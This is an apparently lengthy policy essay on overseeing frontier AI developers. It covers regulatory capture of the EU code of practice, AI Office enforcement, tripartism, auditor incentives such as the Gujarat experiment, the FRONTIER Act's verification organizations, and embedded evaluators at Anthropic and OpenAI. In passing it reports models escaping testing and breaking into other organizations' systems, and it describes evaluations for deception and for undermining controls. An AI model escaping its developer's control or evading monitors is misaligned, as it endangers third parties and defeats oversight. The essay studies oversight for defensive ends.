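The change on discrimination is better evidence of capture than most of the lobbying described so far. The drafters made it after a written request for it, and it can be judged against the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights. But that definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The drafters may have found that argument convincing regardless of who made it. The final text also restored some of what the third draft had removed, so this looks like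 at most what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, where the rule is still better than no rule.

### Who signed

A code that no major developer signs is not much use, so the companies could threaten to refuse to sign. Meta and Google both made that threat during the drafting. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign."

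Most of them signed the code. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Apple attended the company workshops but is not on the list.

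Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the drafters didn't give the companies everything they asked for. Refusing also has limited benefit for Meta, because the AI Office can still investigate it.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could only deal with companies informally. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to demand documents, get access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

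The AI Office used these powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two groups. Some went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks. The second group is encouraging because a regulator that relied only on cooperation could have done little about companies that ignored it.

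In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins during testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do apply if a model gets out of testing and affects the EU market. Both companies signed the code, but that may not settle the matter, because by its own terms the code adds no new legal obligations.

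Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules. The AI Office still calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice," and much of what it knows comes from the companies' own reports. In an open letter summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several nonprofits urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those reports, such as those on computing power and test results.

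### The scientific panel

Some of that capacity could come from a panel of independent experts, which has 60 members according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The panel advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a model that poses a risk across the EU. It met on October 9, shortly before the Commission announced its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its advice helped shape those questions.

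The Act requires panel members to be independent of AI developers. Each must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent conflicts. These rules are sensible, but they work better against consulting contracts than against less direct ties. A professor may have no income from a developer but still need its computing credits for research, or hope it will hire her students. Published declarations would help outsiders notice such ties if the AI Office required members to list research support as well as personal income.

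The panel's independence from the people who drafted the code also matters, as well as its independence from the companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the panel and was one of the chairs who drafted the code. He knows what the drafters meant, which is useful, but he may be slower than a newcomer to conclude that they got something wrong.

### The technical standards that come next

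*An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as a stopgap until Europe adopts harmonized standards. These are technical documents, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the law. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, through committees of experts sent by national standards organizations.

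Company staff and consultants do much of the drafting on standards committees. A company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, while a charity may struggle to send anyone. Standards are therefore more open to industry influence than the code was. Developers had advantages in 2025 too, but independent experts decided what went into each draft of the code. On a standards committee, a developer's employee can propose wording and then help approve it. The technical setting also makes political choices easy to miss. For example, a committee that sets an acceptable error rate for a safety test is deciding how much risk the public should bear.

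Public-interest groups can have some influence without sitting on every committee. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) describes in a note how the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations dealt with the country's standards body in the early 1980s. The federation had the resources to join only about 50 committees at a time. It turned down other invitations "for the time being" but asked for drafts and minutes so it could step in if a committee neglected consumers. This gave the standards body a reason to consider consumers' interests, because the federation would probably have discovered any neglect and caused political trouble. The approach works only if outsiders can read the drafts.

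### Giving a third party real power

The federation's position was a mild version of a remedy that the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite called tripartism. They argued that regulators and companies that meet often can learn to trust each other and find cheaper ways to reduce harm, but that this familiarity also makes capture easier. Rotating officials or giving them rigid rules protects against capture but destroys the cooperation.

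Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, would instead keep the close relationship between regulator and company and add a public-interest group that gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in their negotiations, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Several Australian states had adopted something similar for workplace safety. An elected union representative could accompany the inspector, attend the meetings afterwards, read the report and take enforcement action if the inspector wrongly did nothing.

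The theory uses an example from the political scientist John Scholz in which a factory and a regulator each choose how to treat the other. The example's figures are the tons of pollution removed and the factory's costs.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Factory cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Factory cheats | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

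Cheating pays if the regulator stays flexible, so the regulator has to be willing to punish it. Capture weakens that willingness. Let α be the weight a regulator gives to the company's interests, from 0 for none to 1 for complete capture. Its payoff is then

(1 − α) × public benefit + α × company's payoff

Suppose each ton removed is worth $120,000 to the public. When the factory cheats, strict enforcement removes another 25 tons, worth $3 million, and costs the factory an extra $2 million. The regulator gains 3(1 − α) − 2α, or 3 − 5α, in millions of dollars from strict enforcement, so it stops once α rises above 0.6. The factory can then cheat safely and save $1 million a year compared with cooperating.

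If it costs $400,000 a year in lobbying to win over the regulator that far, the factory will do it. But a public-interest group that can bring its own case can break the deal, so the factory has to win over the group as well. With one group, the bill is $800,000 and capture still pays. With two, it is $1.2 million and no longer worth it. More generally, if there are N groups and each costs as much to win over as the regulator, L, capture pays only when

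(N + 1)L < G

where G is what the company gains from it.

If one group held this role permanently, capturing it would defeat the arrangement. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want its position to be open to challenge. Members can vote out a leader who has grown too friendly with the company, and a rival group can compete for the seat. Members need to see what their representative agreed to, which is one reason the information must reach all of them. Some activists also can't be bought, and if a company fails with just one of them, its whole effort is wasted.

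The opposite danger is that a group treats every compromise as a betrayal and sues companies that are cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that exclusion causes much of this behavior, because groups with no part in real decisions can offer their supporters only symbolic victories. Their answer is plausible, but they describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. Scholz's study of 34 American states found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labor was involved, although weak enforcement may have driven workers to get involved.

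The lobbying calculation also depends on the groups being independent. If three of them rely on one donor, a company that wins over the donor may win over all three. Cultural capture is a bigger problem, since it can affect the nonprofits as well as the regulator without anyone lobbying them. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticizes Ayres and Braithwaite for underestimating such subtle influence.

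### How close the EU came

Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism for enforcing existing rules. They thought it might also suit rule-making, but only if more than one group took part. The EU included hundreds of organizations in its drafting, so it easily met that condition, at least formally. It did much worse at giving the groups information and a role in the bargaining, because they had no access to the company workshops and didn't receive the minutes. One group, the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants and never received it.

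The same division has continued since enforcement began. Companies that signed the code meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply it. Civil society groups sit in a separate Advisory Forum alongside businesses. The forum held only its second meeting on November 16, 2026, when members elected one co-chair from each side. It can advise the Commission but does not take part in negotiations between the AI Office and a developer over a particular model.

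The EU is furthest from tripartism in giving campaign groups little power to bring cases. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so a group can report a developer that seems to be breaking the rules. But if the AI Office does nothing, the group cannot prosecute the developer itself, and EU courts rarely let campaign groups challenge the Commission's decisions. Authors can sue over copyright under other laws, but nobody has a comparable claim over a badly run test for biological weapons risks.

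Full tripartism would be risky here, because a group with all the regulator's information would see details that could help someone steal or misuse a model. A narrower version could give a few vetted groups seats on the taskforce and the right to complain to the AI Office and get a written decision within a fixed time. If the AI Office refused to act, the groups could ask a court to review its reasons.

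## Can private auditors be independent of the companies they audit?

The EU's code and the White House accord both call for outside assessors but let the developer choose them. Public companies choose their own accountants in much the same way, and a well-known weakness of that system is that an auditor who gives a client bad news may lose the client. Yet several proposals for AI would give private auditors even more responsibility, in some cases most of a regulator's work.

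### A market for regulators

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published the best-known proposal of this kind in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that governments can't write technical rules for AI fast enough. Industry standards bodies can, but their technical choices are often political, as in Europe, and the public may not be able to read the standards they write. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, under a license that forbade them to share copies.

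In their scheme, the government chooses the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, and every carmaker must hire one and follow its requirements. One regulator might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving, while another might rely on written rules and inspections. The government tracks the accident rate of each regulator's clients, and can suspend or revoke the regulator's license if that rate is too high.

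Carmakers can switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they can't compete by being lenient, because they must all achieve the result the government has set. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will attract investment in better ways of testing AI, which they doubt the public sector would develop. They would apply the scheme to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find ways around its safeguards. Developers now run much of this testing themselves and decide what counts as a good result.

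But the worst risks from frontier AI are much harder to measure than car accidents. A model might help someone make a pathogen once in ten years, or never, and a careless regulator's record would look perfect until it happened. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its record, which takes the technical expertise it was short of in the first place.

Hadfield and Clark accept that officials must be able to evaluate the private regulators and that companies need several to choose from. They suggest that governments might limit each regulator's share of the market. That could work for banks or employers, but there are only a handful of very large AI developers. A regulator with a limited share might have only one or two clients, and would depend heavily on keeping them.

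### Legal protection for companies that join

Ball drew heavily on this idea but would make joining voluntary. A developer would agree to meet a private body's safety standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone who misused its model could not sue the developer in tort, the area of law that covers compensation for injury and damage. A government commission would license and audit the private bodies. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as a break-in by a model that escaped during testing.

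Ball mainly argues that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks courts would set AI standards slowly and unpredictably. Lawsuits are also a wasteful way to compensate victims, who receive only about half the money awarded, compared with about 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But Ball's proposal has no similar fund, so some victims would get nothing.

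Companies might all choose the most lenient private body. Ball responds that if the commission revoked a body's license for negligence, every developer certified by that body would lose its legal protection. Careful developers would therefore avoid a lax body, since a disaster caused by another client could end their own protection.

This is clever, but it could make the commission afraid to revoke a license. If one body had certified three of the five largest developers, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits at once, even if two of them had done nothing wrong. Their lobbyists could use this as a strong argument for leniency. Ball calls the mechanism a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct.

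A more basic objection is that protection from liability weakens a developer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million of expected harm to other people. A developer that would have to pay for the harm has a good reason to take the precaution, but a protected developer has much less reason unless its private body insists on it. The protection therefore makes the private body's independence even more important. Lawsuits also bring internal documents to light, and the public would lose some of that information.

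Ball suggests two softer versions. One would limit the protection to smaller incidents, for example those causing less than $500 million in damage. The other would have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let the victim prove otherwise. The presumption seems better because a court could still hear evidence that the certificate was wrong, though Ball warns that fewer developers might join.

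To keep the private bodies independent, Ball would consider making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from their boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These are sensible rules for staff and board members, but the developer would still choose the body that certified it.

### When honesty pays

An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it and risk losing the client, or give the company a clean report and risk exposure. If the auditor cares only about money, honesty pays when

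q × L > p × V

where V is the value of the client's future fees, p is the added chance that an adverse report loses the client, q is the chance that somebody exposes a false clean report, and L is what the auditor loses if that happens.

Suppose the client's future fees are worth $50 million and an adverse report raises the chance of losing them by 50 percentage points (p = 0.5). Honesty costs the auditor $25 million on average. If a misleading report has only a 10% chance of being exposed, the auditor's loss from exposure, L, must exceed $250 million for honesty to be more profitable. But if the client can't easily replace the auditor and p falls to 0.05, L only has to exceed $25 million.

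More checking also reduces the penalty needed. With p still at 0.5, raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 50% cuts it from $250 million to $50 million. This may be more practical than threatening enormous penalties, since a firm can't lose more than it has. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world, had a great deal to lose, but it still approved Enron's misleading accounts, and it collapsed in 2002.

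Most auditors are not this cynical, but one who wants to keep a client may, without deciding to lie, find the client's explanations more convincing than they are. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites some evidence from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

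### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing auditors' incentives makes audits more honest comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

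A factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors presumably didn't take them. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose half of them for four changes:

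- Each factory had to use an auditor that the experiment had randomly assigned to it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if these repeat readings showed that their reports were accurate.

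The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the technical agencies also took repeat readings at a random sample of these factories, so the researchers could see how honest the ordinary audits were.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from better incentives and not just from better auditors.

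Pollution also fell under the new system. When the researchers measured it at all the factories about six months after the last audit, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties if reports were accurate, because the regulator reserved those penalties for readings far above the limit.

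In the inequality, random assignment reduced p, because a factory could no longer dismiss its auditor for a bad report. The repeat visits raised q, and accuracy pay raised L. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped by itself. A law that copied only one of the four changes might have a much smaller effect.

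AI audits would also be harder to check. Teams that measure the same chimney in the same month should get similar numbers, but honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's plan for a dangerous model is adequate. Repeat checks would work best on narrower questions, such as how often a model refuses a set of dangerous requests, or whether the servers holding its weights have the protections the company describes. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on certification and professional rules alone, since Gujarat already had both.

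### Why regulators should be paid before they catch anyone

A government could try to make private regulators vigilant by paying them only for the violations they catch. *Both eyes open* uses a mathematical model to show why this would fail. In the model, a regulator decides whether to spend money on good tests, and AI companies see its choice before deciding how careful to be. In the most important case, they are careful if the regulator has invested in good tests and cut corners otherwise.

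In the table, good tests cost the regulator 1 unit, the government pays 1.2 units, and a poor regulator spends nothing and catches nobody.

| | Good regulator | Poor regulator |
|---|---|---|
| What AI companies do | Act safely | Cut corners |
| Regulator's profit if paid only for catching violations | −1 | 0 |
| Regulator's profit if paid first, with repayment for missed violations | 0.2 | 0 |

If the government pays a private regulator only for the violations it finds, a good regulator can't recover the cost of its tests, because companies that know they would be caught don't break the rules. The regulator then stops investing in tests, and the companies start breaking the rules again.

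The alternative is to pay the regulator in advance and take the money back if the government later finds a violation the regulator missed. The good regulator keeps its 1.2 units and spends 1, so it makes a profit, while the poor regulator has to return its payment. If the poor regulator catches nobody, the payment only has to be larger than the extra cost of doing the job well.

In the model, 50 regulators and 50 companies then gradually copy whoever is doing best. Almost no regulators end up investing in good tests when the government pays per violation, but many do when it pays in advance, although some let their standards slip again once the companies are behaving.

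Paying private regulators in advance works only if the government can discover the violations they miss, so it can't hand all the monitoring to private firms. The scheme also depends on companies responding to good regulators. If companies cut corners regardless, even a good regulator will miss some violations and have to return its payment, so it may give up. Firms might also be reluctant to become regulators if one mistake could bankrupt them.

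In the model, the government makes the payments. *Both eyes open* warns that if AI companies set the price themselves, they will probably pay more to regulators they expect to judge them favorably.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed plan for private verification in the United States is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as drawn from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

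The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours |
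| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register, publish a frontier AI framework and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

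The tiers spare small companies, but they also leave a gap because they require revenue as well as spending. A research company could spend $20 billion on a powerful model, use it only internally and earn almost nothing. It would then avoid both the audit and the IVO unless it belonged to a richer group. Officials could raise the thresholds later but not lower them.

In the annual audit, unlike in the IVO's assessment, the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own frontier AI framework, its written rules for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that promised very little could pass, although a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

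The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways, such as through a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

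This is much more demanding than the White House accord, but it asks a private firm to make a political judgment. Suppose a model would speed up medical research for millions of people but slightly raise the chance of a deadly attack. Engineers can estimate both effects, but they have no special authority to decide whether the benefit justifies the risk. Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to settle such questions before private regulators started work. The bill gives the IVO a general formula and lets the under secretary decide how much further guidance to provide.

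An IVO would get access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't get the findings softened before officials saw them. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether that was enough. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

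If the IVO concluded that new evidence undermined an earlier favorable finding, it would have to say so within seven days. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could consider an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model.

A report can be poor without pointing to an imminent catastrophe. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but the bill sets no specific fine for rejecting the IVO's advice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model and had Ball as a fellow, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps earlier. That would be a considerable improvement, because finding a developer's precautions inadequate is not much use if the developer can simply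 disagree.

### Who would choose and pay the verifier?

The bill includes some safeguards for independence. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry before it gets a license, report where its money comes from and check its staff for conflicts of interest. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the IVO lost that independence, submitted a misleading plan, failed to follow its plan in a way that damaged its work, or used obsolete methods.

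The IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This is close to what *Both eyes open* recommends, because the IVO is penalized for missing a problem but gets paid whether or not it finds one. The rule also gives the IVO a strong reason to put its concerns in writing.

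But the developer would choose the IVO. The bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives requires each very large developer to retain one but doesn't say who pays, though presumably the developer would. For the annual audit, the developer may pay the auditor but may not make payment depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent a developer from promising a bonus for a clean report, but they don't prevent it from hiring a different auditor the following year, so p in the inequality could remain high.

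The bill also reduces L by protecting IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue an IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO that had carelessly approved the model responsible. This protection is defensible because insurers might otherwise refuse to cover a small firm for a disaster of that size, and then nobody would do the work. But a careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its license and reputation.

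That may not be enough. Suppose an IVO has four clients, each worth $50 million in future fees. Losing its license would cost it $200 million, less than the $250 million needed to make honesty more profitable in the earlier example. The real loss could be lower if the IVO's owners have other businesses to fall back on, or higher if they have a reputation worth protecting.

Two simple changes would help. The first is to stop letting developers choose their own IVOs. The government could charge all very large developers a fee, put the money in a central fund and assign licensed IVOs by lottery for fixed terms. Some IVOs might lack the expertise for a particular developer, but the bill already lets them subcontract specialized work. A public lottery would be safer than letting an official assign IVOs, because an official could send a friendly one to an ally and a hostile one to a critic.

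The second change is to repeat a random sample of the IVOs' work. The bill would already let the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time, including to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but it doesn't require these checks to be regular, random or done by a different IVO. In Gujarat, auditors knew that an independent agency would recheck a fifth of their readings. A similar rule for IVOs would probably do more to keep them honest than another declaration of interests.

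Secrecy makes outside checks harder. The public could not use records requests to obtain the assessment reports and supporting material the government holds. The developer would publish its redacted copy with a reason for each redaction, but only the under secretary and federal and state attorneys general could trigger a formal review of whether it had redacted too much. A researcher who suspected that a developer had hidden an embarrassing finding would have to persuade one of them to trigger a review.

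The government could also abuse its control over licenses. The bill requires independence from the AI industry but not from the administration, and the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary. An IVO that had approved a model from a company the president disliked might worry about losing its license. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licenses, and publishing their advice would make a political decision easier to spot.

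An under secretary who was too friendly to the industry could do less visible harm by licensing no IVOs. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, so the requirement would never take effect.

The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs had licenses, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones out and how independent of the industry they were. The office couldn't revoke a license or order a new assessment. But it answers to Congress and has no developers as clients, so it is well placed to say if IVOs have become too close to the developers they audit.

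### The bill's prospects and a government alternative

The FRONTIER Act has gone to committee but has not become law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Act would displace similar state laws, which makes it more valuable to developers and harder for some states to accept.

OpenAI supports mandatory audits, even though the most expensive duties in the FRONTIER Act would fall only on companies as large as OpenAI. But a developer could sincerely support audits and still prefer to choose its own auditor. Its views on how auditors should be appointed and paid would therefore be a better test of its position than its general support for audits.

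Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, favors mandatory government review instead. Government examiners wouldn't depend on fees from developers, so they wouldn't lose income by displeasing one. Mandatory review would also remove the evaluator's fear of losing access, which weakens CAISI's voluntary tests. But the government would need many more experts, and officials would still face political pressure.

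*Both eyes open* uses a model to compare government and private regulators. A government regulator that detects unsafe behavior as well as the best private ones deters more of it, because it never cuts its effort to save money. But it also keeps intervening when the risks are low and society would be better off letting companies move quickly. Private regulators stop investing in those cases because it isn't profitable. The model therefore favors private regulators when nobody knows how large the risks are, but less strongly when an accident would mostly hurt people outside the company, as a catastrophe would.

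The comparison assumes that both kinds of regulator are equally competent, which nobody has tested for frontier AI. Governments could also use both. IVOs could do the continuous work, which needs many specialists, while CAISI repeated a random sample of their tests. The government would need far fewer experts than if it reviewed every model itself, and the IVOs would know that CAISI might check their work.

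### Audits in Illinois and a plan for better ones

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require similar annual audits in its middle tier, starting a year after it became law, so both might begin at about the same time. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 315 among the state laws the federal bill is meant to displace.

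Either law would need competent auditors, and there aren't many yet. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues set out what a proper audit should involve. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical problems well, but their employers could benefit if more companies had to buy audits.

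The proposal would have auditors examine a whole company, including its security, computing hardware, internal use of models and how its managers make safety decisions. They would look for risks from misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. This scope is broader than that of the FRONTIER Act, which concentrates on catastrophes.

Audit findings would also expire when their assumptions no longer held. If an auditor finds that a model refuses requests for help with weapons, and the developer retrains it a month later, the finding may no longer be true. The proposal would combine occasional detailed reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly.

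Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people who move between auditing and the AI industry to wait before starting their new jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favorable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine. They want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, which is a useful addition to the FRONTIER Act's definition of independence.

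They would also create an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress set up in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates bad audits and imposes fines. A similar body for AI could raise the chance that somebody exposes a false report and the penalty for writing one.

The accounting board is only a partial model, though, because public companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the reform did not pass. In 2013 they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Reform may be easier in AI because the industry has no long-established auditing firms to defend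 the present system.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how far outsiders should trust an audit. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses particular systems. They recommend this level as a minimum for frontier AI, and say the companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the second, which requires more access to private information and a broader look at the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level.

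The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Until they are, even an auditor with no financial ties to a developer will have to take some of the developer's claims on trust. Random assignment and central payment can give an auditor good reasons to report a hidden problem, but the auditor also needs enough access to find it.

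## Does it help to place outside evaluators inside the companies?

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a company's staff, systems and records as an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026, a few months after disclosing that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Most auditors see only what a company decides to show them. An embedded evaluator can read an incident report before anyone edits it and ask the engineer who wrote it what it leaves out. But evaluators may also come to like the people they work with and become reluctant to make trouble for the company.

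### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators in a September 12 essay urging the industry to slow down. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites an October Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control during negotiations over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more flexible, and announced its terms on October 15.

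Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share those details when there is a strong enough reason.

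METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and the company can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

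Donors fund METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need evaluation fees to survive. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires that evaluators not depend on the company operationally, and METR doesn't fully meet that standard. AI companies give METR the model access and free usage it needs for both its research and its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

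No law requires Anthropic to keep METR's evaluators inside the company, so it could presumably end the arrangement with some embarrassment. No government seems to have a right to the findings either. Officials can read the published reports, but they might never learn the details of a finding that Anthropic could redact.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations that examine different parts of its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each one does, and the assessors have published some of their own terms.

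| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks on site |
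| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish |

OpenAI lets the assessors use some of the resources its own researchers have, such as unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo can look only at agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavorable.

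OpenAI also picks the employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees.

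Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for three nights in August. If the system's logs are within its agreed scope, Apollo can look for the gap and publish what it finds. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The public would then know that something was missing from Apollo's findings, but not that the monitoring system had been off for three nights.

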